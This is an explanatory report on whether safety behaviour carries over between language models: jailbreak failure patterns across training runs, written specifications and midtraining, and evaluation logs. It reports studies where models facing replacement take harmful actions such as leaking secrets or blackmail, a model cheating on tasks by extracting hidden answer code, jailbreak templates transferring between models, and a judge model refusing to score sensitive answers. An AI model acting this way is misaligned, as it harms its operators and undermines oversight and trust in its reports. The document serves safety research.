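Twenty answers give only an estimate of how often a model fails on a prompt. Because of this sampling noise, even two identical models' measured failure rates would not correlate at exactly 1, so a correlation of 0.77 could understate how alike two models are.

Chang and colleagues first measured how consistent each model's failure rates were. They calculated the rates separately from the odd-numbered and even-numbered answers, then correlated the two sets. Each half contains only ten answers, so a standard formula, 2h / (1 + h), converts the correlation h into a reliability for all twenty.

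In an invented example, the halves correlate at 0.905 for both A's model and B's. The reliability of each is then 2 × 0.905 / 1.905, or 0.95. If the two models have an observed correlation r of 0.77, the corrected correlation is:

r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B) = 0.77 / √(0.95 × 0.95) = 0.81

With this much noise, even a perfect copy of A's model would have an observed correlation of only about 0.95, so the correction compares 0.77 with 0.95 instead of with 1. This makes little difference to the main result. Without the correction, the averages in one group of twelve models were 0.930 for same-run pairs and 0.767 for same-recipe pairs.

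### Would it help to have the seed?

A could include its seeds in the recipe. Chang and colleagues tested whether this would help by repeating one of Ai2's pretraining runs twice from its original seed, on their own hardware. They confirmed that the starting weights matched Ai2's exactly.

Reusing the seed helped very little. After post-training, models from the two reruns correlated with models from the original run at 0.839 and 0.842, compared with an average of 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from the same run. Reusing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two averages.

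In a shorter test, Chang and colleagues started several runs from the same weights and seed, and most of the weights differed slightly between runs after the first training step. These rounding differences then grew. By the end of the first full rerun, its weights were 94% as far from the original run's weights as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

The change of hardware does not explain the result. The two reruns used the same type of processor and software as each other, yet models from one correlated with models from the other at only 0.851, so B would probably have had the same problem on A's own machines. Chang and colleagues did not turn on the software settings that force a fixed order of calculation, so the results of a fully deterministic run might match more closely.

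Post-training was much easier to repeat than pretraining. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time from the same base models with the same seeds, changing only how the work was divided between processors. The repeats correlated with the originals at 0.9999 after correction, and refusal rates moved by at most 2.2 percentage points on any source of prompts. If A can share only one set of weights, B could get very close to A's finished model by starting from A's base model and repeating the post-training.

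### Checks on the result

The same pattern appeared in smaller models. At 150 million parameters, same-run pairs correlated at 0.988 and same-recipe pairs at 0.784. At 300 million, the correlations were 0.981 and 0.770. The gap was somewhat wider at both sizes than at 1 billion parameters, so it might shrink as models grow.

Drawing that conclusion from three model sizes would be risky. The judge counted 78% of the smallest models' answers as failures, which left less room for results to differ between prompts. When Chang and colleagues counted harmful answers instead of all non-refusals, the trend reversed, and the gap was 0.064 at 150 million parameters and 0.165 at 1 billion.

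As a second check, Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples in the Tülu 3 mixture, which has 866,138 examples in total, with the same number from other public collections. They then post-trained three of the base models again. The gap between same-run and same-recipe pairs hardly changed, at 0.178 compared with 0.175 before.

But models from the same pretraining run correlated at only 0.558 when one was trained on the Tülu 3 safety data and the other on the replacement, far below the 0.811 for models from separate runs trained on the same safety data. The finding that the run matters more than the data therefore applies only to pretraining data. If A's recipe listed only "public safety datasets" and not the examples, that omission could make B's behaviour differ from A's more than repeating the pretraining would. A closer substitute might have lowered the correlation less,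 though, because the Tülu 3 safety data had about 10,000 examples of refusing harmless requests and the replacement had none.

The judge could also have introduced error. Two models from the same run often write nearly identical answers, so the judge may make the same mistake on both, which would make them look more alike than they are. To test this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one or what the judge had decided. With their labels, same-run pairs correlated at 0.635 and same-recipe pairs at 0.479, without the noise correction. The difference was 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 for the judge on the same answers. The gap is probably real, but its size is much less certain than it appears from the judge's labels alone.

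### How much does a correlation of 0.81 matter?

The answer depends on what B wants to do with A's results.

| Measure | Same run | Same recipe, new run |
|---|---|---|
| The best of 91 attack templates on one model is also the best on the other | 67% of pairs | 27% of pairs |
| A template's lead of 10 to 20 points over another is reversed | 2.2% of cases | 25.3% of cases |
| A prompt that breaks one model at least nine times in ten does the same to the other | 75.0% of cases | 60.9% of cases |
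| On the tenth of prompts that most often break one model, how often the other fails by comparison | 99.4% as often | 93.1% as often |

If B wants to know which attack to defend against first, A's results are a poor guide. The 27% figure exaggerates the change, because the best template may be only slightly ahead of the next one. If one template works 84% of the time and another 82%, a tiny difference between the models can change which is best. Even between models from the same run, the best template differed a third of the time. But near-ties cannot explain why a lead of 10 to 20 points was reversed in a quarter of comparisons between runs.

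The pattern of failures is also distinctive enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and, by comparing failure rates, correctly identified the other model from the same run all 75 times. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they were still right 98% of the time on average. Identifying the data recipe of a run they had not used for reference was much harder, and they succeeded for 24 of 50 models.

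A's results do, however, give B a useful general idea of what works against its model. The prompts that most often broke one model broke another model from the same recipe 93% as often. Only about 2 prompts in 1,000 broke one model at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10% of the time. B could start with A's list of successful jailbreaks and expect most of them to work against its own model, but it couldn't assume that the list was complete or that the ranking would be the same.

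The recipe also affects how often a model fails more than which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues estimated that the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in average failure rate among the 150 models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The post-training result fits Fraser and colleagues' earlier finding that a fine-tuning seed can shift a model's average harmfulness.

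The 49% estimate for the data recipe's share is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 12% to 70%. With a second automatic judge, the estimate fell to 23% and the share for the pretraining run rose to 49%. The study therefore does not establish that the data recipe is the main influence on a model's average failure rate.

As scored by the main judge, a single model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points. If A and B each trained one model with the same recipe, the difference between their failure rates would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. That is small compared with the models' average failure rate of 52.8%, but it would be serious if a company had promised a rate below 2%. These results don't show whether the spread would shrink in proportion when failures are rare.

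### The last 1% of the training data

The same-recipe models above had the same training data throughout, but a written recipe may be vague about which data a model was trained on and when. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) examined the effect of changing only the end of pretraining.

The researchers started with a 1-billion-parameter model from OLMo 2, a family of open models from Ai2. The model was partly trained, on about 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of that amount. Each copy received a different kind of text: ordinary web text, filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then had the same post-training.

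Post-training began with example answers, including refusals. After this stage, the web-text and safety-text models were within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. A developer testing them at that point would have had little reason to prefer either.

The next stage trained both models on pairs of answers to make them more helpful. Across three sets of harmful requests, this lowered the web-text model's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text model's by 24.0. Lu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to teach both models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The models learned the task equally well, but the web-text model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety-text model's by 6.1.

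The position of the safety text in training mattered as well as its content. A separate comparison used two models trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. On one set of unsafe requests, refusal fell by 34.8 points for the model trained on the safety text last and by 50.7 points for the model trained on it first. If A's recipe lists the datasets without their order, B could therefore train a model that looks right halfway through post-training but refuses far fewer unsafe requests by the end.

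The safety-text model kept more refusals, but this did not clearly make it safer. It also refused more harmless requests, and a harmful-content classifier found at most a weak difference between the two models' answers.

The effect faded when the last 500 million tokens were a smaller share of the training data. The safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point effect varied so much between seeds that the true effect might be zero. This suggests that a few hundred million tokens at the end of a frontier model's pretraining would make little difference.

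However, the share of training seems to matter more than the number of tokens. In a model already trained on 49 billion tokens, Lu and colleagues still found a clear effect from 50 million tokens of safety text, about 0.1% of the total, but almost none from 5 million. For a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion, and they did not test a final stage that large. They recommend that developers report what a model was trained on last along with its scores.

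### What a fully open recipe contains

The work by Chang and colleagues was possible because Ai2 publishes much more than finished weights. Even so, they had to reconstruct some details.

| Part of the recipe | What Ai2 released | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (DataDecide) | The data, the training code, the starting weights and saved checkpoints | A file of training settings, the exact software versions and the optimizer state, which training software uses to calculate each update |
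| Post-training (Tülu 3 and OLMo 2) | The examples, the preference pairs, the main settings, the commands and the model after each stage | The exact version of the code for each run |

The researchers recovered most of the pretraining settings from Ai2's scripts. They could confirm the starting weights by comparing them with the released ones, but they couldn't match the exact software or processor type.

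One attempt to reproduce the post-training of OLMo 2 1B shows how a small error in the documentation can go unnoticed. The researchers started from the weights named in Ai2's model card and followed the published commands. The resulting model's refusal rates were within 3 percentage points of Ai2's on all seven sources of prompts. Someone who checked only those averages would have concluded that the reproduction had succeeded.

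However, the new model and Ai2's differed in which prompts they failed on. Their prompt-by-prompt failure rates correlated at 0.811 before noise correction, whereas two of the researchers' own models with different post-training seeds correlated at 0.933. When the researchers compared the weights directly, they found that Ai2 had started from another checkpoint in the same repository. Starting from that checkpoint raised the correlation to 0.949. On one source, the refusal rate was now 5.2 points lower than Ai2's, but the researchers' own two seeds differed by 5.6 points there.

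The researchers could find the mistake because Ai2 had published both the finished model and the alternative checkpoints. An outsider could not do this with a typical frontier model. Frontier developers generally describe their training data and methods in broad terms, but they do not publish the full pretraining data, the training code or the intermediate checkpoints, even for gpt-oss-120b, which has public weights. A partner company might get more under a private contract, but the public cannot check how complete that material is.

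### What is unknown about frontier models

Chang and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had compared jailbreaks across repeated pretraining runs, and their own went no higher than 1 billion parameters because of the computing time required. Each of their pretraining reruns took about 745 processor-hours. They cite another team whose 7-billion-parameter runs each took about 15,000 processor-hours on an older type of processor.

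Repeated training runs of a frontier model may produce more consistent safety behaviour. Frontier developers can train on far more safety examples than the roughly 110,000 used here, and the safety data strongly influenced which jailbreaks worked. With enough of this data, two different base models might learn nearly the same refusals. This is only a guess, because Chang and colleagues changed the content of the safety data but not the amount.

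Other results suggest the opposite. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image model, trained on about 300 million images, and its accuracy on damaged images still varied with the seed. They suggest that as models improve, a larger share of the remaining errors may depend on details that the training data does not determine. Frontier post-training also relies on reinforcement learning, which Chang and colleagues left out. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task was enough to make two models' refusal rates diverge after starting almost equal.

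## Can a written specification carry safety behaviour to a different model?

A written specification can shift the behaviour of different models in the same direction, but it doesn't determine how often each one will fail. A company that has only another company's specification first has to turn it into training data, and much of the result depends on choices the specification leaves open.

### What a specification contains

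Published specifications mix firm rules with descriptions of character. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides OpenAI's Model Spec into 46 statements, the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 49, and the rules that DeepMind wrote in 2022 for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, into 23.

OpenAI's Model Spec rules out extremist content, but it also calls for empathy and "rational" optimism. Under the spec, a refusal should usually be one sentence with a short apology and no preaching, and OpenAI's platform-level rules outrank instructions from users. In one of the spec's worked examples, a tobacco company asks for a business plan, and the model should write it without raising moral concerns.

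The document doesn't affect a model until somebody applies it. B could paste it into the system prompt, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, found that adversarial prompts broke a character created by a system prompt more easily than one created by training.

### From text to training data

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, uses a written specification, called a constitution, to compare a model's answers. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a judge, which is also a language model, picks one based on a principle from the constitution, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The model learns only from the judge's choices, so it also learns any mistakes the judge makes in interpreting a principle.

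Maiya and colleagues adapted this method for character training, which shapes an assistant's personality and apparent values. Frontier developers have not fully disclosed their own versions. The researchers wrote 11 short constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements, for characters such as "loving", "sarcastic" and "misaligned". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read a constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. A small model answered the same prompts without the constitution, and the researchers trained it to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. They then trained the small model on 12,000 self-descriptions and conversations with itself that it had generated.

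They applied this process to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. To compare the results, they repeatedly offered each model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and let it adopt one without naming it. A judge guessed which trait the model had chosen, and they used the guesses to rank each model's preferences. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards.

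This is good evidence that a page of text can make quite different models more alike. But the three models also shared a teacher and a method of generating data, which B would not get from the constitution alone. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so it may have been especially good at recognising traits it had taught.

The rankings also measure a model's style more than its safety. When the researchers asked several of the trained Llama models where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all refused, each in its own style. Two models could have the same character and still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

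Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in 2024, trains a model to reason over a written specification. A model receives the relevant rules with each prompt and writes out how they apply before it answers. The developers keep the good examples, delete the rules from the prompts and train on what remains, so the model has to recall the rules. They then use reinforcement learning, with a judge model that is given the rules and scores the answers.

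Both methods train the model on chats. A newer approach adds a stage called midtraining, between pretraining and chat training, in which the model trains on documents about the specification. A language model writes these documents in the style of ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts, emails and research papers.

### Model spec midtraining

Example chats show a model what to do but often don't explain why. A model trained on chats to prefer cream cheese to Brie might learn to favour affordable things, American things or just cream cheese.

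In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents could determine what a model learns from example chats. They wrote two specifications, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese. The affordability model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. So if A gave B its example chats without the specification, B's model could learn something from them that A didn't intend.

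Li and colleagues then ran a test closer to safety, in which the model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets. They wrote a specification explaining why a model should not put its own survival first. The example chats were simple exchanges with a user, quite unlike the test.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
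|---|---|---|
| General instruction training only | 68% | 54% |
| Example chats with written reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then example chats | 5% | 7% |

The main results average four training seeds, so one lucky run does not explain them. The advantage shrank on Qwen3-32B as Li and colleagues increased the number of example chats to 80,000. By then both methods had brought harmful actions close to zero, so the test could no longer show which was better.

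In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce these results. Li and colleagues had released the example chats, the evaluation and the weights from the midtraining stage, but not the training code or the general instruction data. Baines and colleagues rebuilt the missing parts and repeated the chat training. After this training, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 6% of the time and Qwen3 did so 10.9% of the time, close to the published figures. However, they began from weights that Li and colleagues had already midtrained, so their success shows that an outsider can repeat the chat stage but doesn't show that B could reach the same result from the specification.

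The cheese experiment was less reliable on other models. Baines and colleagues ran it, including the midtraining, on six models from different developers. They measured whether the documents and chats together did more than the sum of their separate effects. In an invented example, a model favours affordable items 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 60% with documents alone, 55% with chats alone and 80% with both. The interaction is:

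80 − 55 − 60 + 50 = 15 percentage points

Of the twelve tests, two for each model, six found a clear positive interaction, one was borderline and five found no clear effect. Llama had the largest interaction for pro-American values, at 16 points, but none for affordability. Mistral's Nemo had a 20-point interaction for affordability but no clear effect for pro-American values. Each condition had only one seed, so some of this variation may be chance. Even so, B couldn't assume that a method that worked on A's model would work equally well on B's.

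### Trying the method on Gemini

In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team tried the approach on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. Li gave feedback on the team's write-up, but the team used its own list of desirable traits, data and starting checkpoint. The project therefore tested whether the method works on another developer's model, not whether Gemini could acquire the behaviour of the models Li and colleagues had trained.

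The chat training carried over best, improving results on all four of the team's safety tests by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. In one test, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions. Another was based on the same kind of email scenario that Li and colleagues used. Midtraining helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gain from chat training. The model's general abilities changed little.

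Before this, the team had spent many weeks of staff time on midtraining without a positive result, and the model often lost general abilities. The team suspects it helped to start from a pretrained checkpoint rather than one already trained to chat. Midtraining a finished assistant could remove its ability to use tools, which made the safety test results harder to interpret, because a model that cannot use a tool may appear to be refusing.

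The example data also caused problems. In one early attempt, the team tried to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model began asking for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" The team built a tool that finds and counts such patterns in a dataset and helps remove them. The team also mixed the new examples with ordinary chat data, which reduced the damage to other skills.

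The team's first specification was a short list of traits, and the documents generated from it applied those traits in situations where they didn't fit. The version that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when to set them aside. If A's specification is only a list, B may have to write the missing explanations, which may not match what A intended.

The team did not test most of these fixes separately, so it is unclear which ones B would need, and B might also need others. The team's generated documents often included a character who is frustrated with Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right all along, so the team had to instruct the generating model to avoid this. The team expects the output of other language models to have its own recurring patterns.

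### One clause, two readings

B also has to interpret the text. Under the imminent-harm clause in OpenAI's Model Spec, which Ahmed and colleagues used in their audit, the assistant should "proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm". But it should also avoid advice that could cause physical injury if wrong, acknowledge its lack of expertise and offer only generic safety advice.

Suppose a user writes that her father has collapsed and isn't breathing, and that an ambulance is ten minutes away. A reader who thinks the clause is meant to save lives would have the assistant explain chest compressions step by step, because the father may die without them. Another reader, following the detailed wording, would have the assistant leave out the steps because chest compressions can injure someone if done badly. The assistant would instead say that it has no medical training and tell her to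 follow the emergency operator's instructions.

In a similar case in the audit, the automatic judges applied the stricter reading and marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues thought the judges had followed the clause's wording rather than its intent. The consequences would be more serious in training than in an audit. If A's examples included CPR instructions and B's judge penalised them, B would train its model to give the opposite answer to A's under the same clause.

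This problem also makes the audit's overall scores harder to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers, three of which had published specifications. For those three, the main score was how often a developer's models satisfied its own specification, with the same model acting as judge. The score was 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures don't estimate how often the models break their specifications in ordinary use. Google's score is especially uncertain because it depends on the old Sparrow rules, which Google may not have trained its Gemini models to follow.

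### Conflicts and gaps

For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, looking for those that bring principles into conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers put the requests to 12 models, five of them from OpenAI.

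Three language models then judged by majority vote whether the five OpenAI models' answers complied with the Model Spec. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, all five models complied on 76.1% and all five failed on 1.1%. In another 1,000, chosen because the five models' answers differed widely, all five complied on only 17.9% and all five failed on 5.1%.

On some of these requests, every answer breaks a rule. For example, a request for risky information may come from a genuine researcher, so refusing breaks the principle of assuming best intentions, while helping may break a safety principle. The Model Spec does not list every such risk, so the model has to decide which principle matters more, and B's model may decide differently from A's.

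For other requests, the specification leaves gaps. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. The judges passed all of these answers. A's and B's models could therefore both comply with the specification even if one was far more useful to a person in danger.

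Differences in size and training, as well as unclear wording, could explain why the five OpenAI models disagree. But B's model would also differ from A's in size and training, probably by more than the OpenAI models differ from each other.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. The two gave the same verdict on only 67.5% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. Claude judged the answer inaccurate because it left out established science, while o3 found no false statements in it and judged it compliant.

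Developers use judges like these to select and correct training examples, so disagreements between judges can affect the trained model. If A used Claude as its judge and B used o3, the two judges would disagree on about a third of these answers, even given the same specification. They would probably agree more often on ordinary requests, since Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult.

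### Do reasons carry further than examples?

No specification can cover every request. Supporters of detailed specifications reasonably reply that a model that has learned why a rule exists can work out what to do when no rule applies. If so, B could learn more from a page explaining the reasons for the rules than from a large collection of A's examples.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4. The model sometimes behaved badly in invented scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

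The researchers then generated new answers to such scenarios using instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethical reasons. As before, the assistant resisted every temptation in these answers, but training on them cut the rate to about 3%. Some of the comparisons were repeated with exactly 8,000 examples in each dataset and gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. The answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways, so it is hard to credit the improvement to the reasons alone.

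Another dataset, less similar to the test, contained chats in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one test.

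To produce this advice, Claude drafted each answer, reread the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit it. The trained model's rate of bad behaviour was 19% when the researchers left out the rewriting, compared with about 1% when they included it. But the rewriting depended on Claude's understanding of the constitution as well as on the text. The Gemini team also saw improvements when Gemini wrote and refined its own examples, so other models can do this work, though they may interpret the text differently.

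Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one of their tests. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

These experiments used models closer to the frontier than those in most of the work on quantization and repeated training, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash are commercial models. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind each tested their own models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organisations may find that undocumented details matter, or that their base models respond differently.

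Li and colleagues compared reasons with rules more directly. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed sub-rules to match the second in length. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions in the email test, but explanations did more to stop the model from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, such reasoning fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. B would therefore have reason to prefer a specification that explains the values behind its rules, although adding detail also helped.

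Baines and colleagues found that training models on documents about a rule was much less effective than giving them examples of it. They invented a charter for assigning crews to trading voyages, trained models on documents about its seven clauses and then gave them examples of only five. GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters, learned those five almost perfectly. It followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version not trained on the documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents helped, but a safety rule that a model follows half the time gives little protection.

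Training a model on examples of some rules can make it use other rules less. In another experiment, the researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about an invented programming language and then on examples that used four of its rules. The model's use of four other rules that the examples left out fell from about 75% to 50%.

Midtraining was also fragile when the example chats contained mistakes. In a separate version of the trading experiment, every example was consistent with both the charter and maximum profit. When the two later conflicted, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the newly trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

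The effect was smaller in the email test, where midtraining still offered some protection. Reversing 2% of the examples raised Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without midtraining. B would need to check its example chats carefully even if it had trained its model on a clear specification.

Later training can also remove the benefit. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of fictional accounts of AI systems behaving well, then trained it to reason about mathematics, code and other questions. On realistic tasks where the model acted on its own, it did no better overall than a model trained without the fictional accounts.

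OpenAI's result does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's. OpenAI used stories instead of documents about a specification and left out safety training, whereas Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with harmlessness training. B's later training may therefore determine whether B keeps what it learned from the specification.

B could easily miss such a failure if it only asked the model about its rules. The two trading models that followed the charter 90% and 13% of the time answered questions on its clauses similarly well, and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. The difference appeared only when they had to choose a crew.

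## What can evaluation logs show about a model that was not itself tested?

An evaluation log shows how one model behaved in one set of tests. It is evidence about a second model only if there is a separate reason to think the two behave alike. Suppose company A gives company B the full log behind its safety report. B can check how A arrived at its 2% failure rate, which it couldn't do with the report alone. But every answer in the log came from A's model, so B still has to work out whether the 2% applies to its own model.

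### What a complete log contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a log as a record of everything the tested system received, each step it took and what it produced. The paper is about agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. An agent's log should include every tool call and its result, along with the model's written reasoning where testers can see it. Kirgis and colleagues would also include the grader's instructions and decision, because poor grading can produce a misleading score even when the model's behaviour is clear.

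Inspect, an open-source testing program from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), saves much of this automatically. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, each log records the task, the model, the settings, any errors, and the input, output and score for every test item. If someone later corrects a score, the log keeps the old one and can record who changed it and why. By default, though, Inspect keeps the raw messages to and from the model's provider only for the first few calls and for calls that fail. B might need the rest to confirm that A sent every prompt in the same format.

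The log also has to identify exactly which model A tested. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) recorded the model version, a hash of its weights file, and details of the serving setup for every run. The hash is a short code that changes if the file's contents change. If A's log included the same details, B could tell whether its own copy of the model and its setup matched A's.

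### Three uses for a log

B can use the log to recompute A's scores, repeat the tests on A's model, or predict how a different model will behave.

B can recompute the scores without the model by marking A's stored answers again, perhaps with a stricter definition of harmful help. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated results from two public leaderboards without running any agents. Inspect has a rescoring command that, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, saves the new scores in a separate file by default, so B could compare them with A's.

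However, rescoring can require more than the log. UK AISI's *inspect score* command carries a warning that it runs code named in the log and uses the model connection recorded there. If A's judge was a commercial model that its provider has since withdrawn, B could read A's scores but not reproduce them.

To repeat the tests, B needs access to A's model as well as the prompts and settings. A repeat can show whether A's result was partly due to lucky sampling. But even a perfect match would only confirm what A reported about its own model.

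To predict how a different model will behave, B has to accept two claims:

1. A's model rarely fails on this kind of prompt.
2. B's model responds to this kind of prompt much as A's does.

The log is evidence for the claim about A's model, but not for the claim that the two models are alike. If A tested ten times as many prompts, B would know the failure rate of A's model more precisely, but it would know no more about whether its own model was similar.

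Evidence that the two models are similar has to come from outside the evaluation logs. Matching hashes would show that B has A's exact weights, and matching settings would remove most of the remaining doubt. If B has quantized the weights, fine-tuned them or trained a new model from A's recipe, B has to rely on experiments with other models, which found that each of these steps can change refusals. B could instead compare the two models directly by running A's prompts on its own model, but that would be retesting.

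Matching scores are weak evidence that two models behave alike. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tested their own Brazilian Portuguese model, Manacá, and another team's model, Tucano2-qwen, on 184 requests that a model should answer. Each model wrongly refused 17 requests, but they refused none of the same ones. The two models had unrelated pretraining runs, so some difference was likely.

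### What 300 clean results establish

Suppose A's log contains 300 harmful requests and no failures. If A's model fails on each request with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean log is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, and a worse model would do so less often. A clean log of 300 tests therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit, so A would need about 30,000 clean results to support a limit of 0.01%.

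The limit applies only to A's model, in A's setup, on the kind of prompt that A used. If all 300 requests were in English and about weapons, the results don't show how the model handles requests for help with fraud in Arabic. Even within the 1% limit, A's model could give up to about 1,000 harmful answers a month if customers sent it 100,000 similar requests.

The trials also have to be independent. If A ran only ten different requests thirty times each, and the model always responded to a given request in the same way, the log would have 300 entries but only ten separate pieces of evidence. The same calculation would then give a limit of about 26%. Scoring mistakes also weaken the result. If the judge misses half of all failures, 300 apparently clean results support a limit of only about 2%.

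Even a correct limit on the failure rate is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve, because the calculation treats the prompts as a random sample, while an attacker searches for ones that work. Suppose a model fails on one in 10,000 possible rewordings of a harmful request. A test of 300 random rewordings would find no failures 97% of the time. But an attacker whose software tried 50,000 would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works, and could then reuse or share it. Attackers can also do better than random guessing by building on attempts that almost worked.

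B would learn more from a record of A's red-teaming if it included how many attacks the testers tried and how they chose them. But the testers were looking for attacks that work on A's model, and the best attack on one model is often not the best on another, even when both come from the same recipe.

### The same answers can give different scores

A log doesn't always determine the score. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

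GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules for handling attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
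| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They describe capability, and a longer time horizon doesn't mean that a model is more or less likely to refuse harmful requests. But safety testers have to make similar choices, such as how to score a model that agrees to help with a crime and then gives useless instructions. They also have to choose how to treat unusable results. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists one command that removes items from a finished log's statistics and another that scores them as empty attempts. B therefore needs A's scoring rules as well as its answers.

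The Manacá project shows how a scoring problem can go unnoticed in a safety test. Menezes and colleagues used a Claude model to score answers to six safety questions. For two of the questions, the Claude model refused to score the answers of all six models compared, whatever the answer was. Its provider's system returned each refusal as a normal response rather than an error, so the software averaged the other four scores.

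The researchers searched the project's earlier records and found the same problem in eight reports. The averages were correct for the questions the judge had scored, so the researchers left the data unchanged and revised the reports to show how many questions each average covered. A judge will probably refuse to score the most sensitive questions most often, and these may be the ones B most needs to know about.

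Menezes and colleagues also gave Manacá 218 harmful requests and used a simple rule to detect refusals. The rule classified all but six responses as refusals. When they read those six, they found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and counted only one as a real failure. This lowered the failure rate from 2.8% to about 0.5%.

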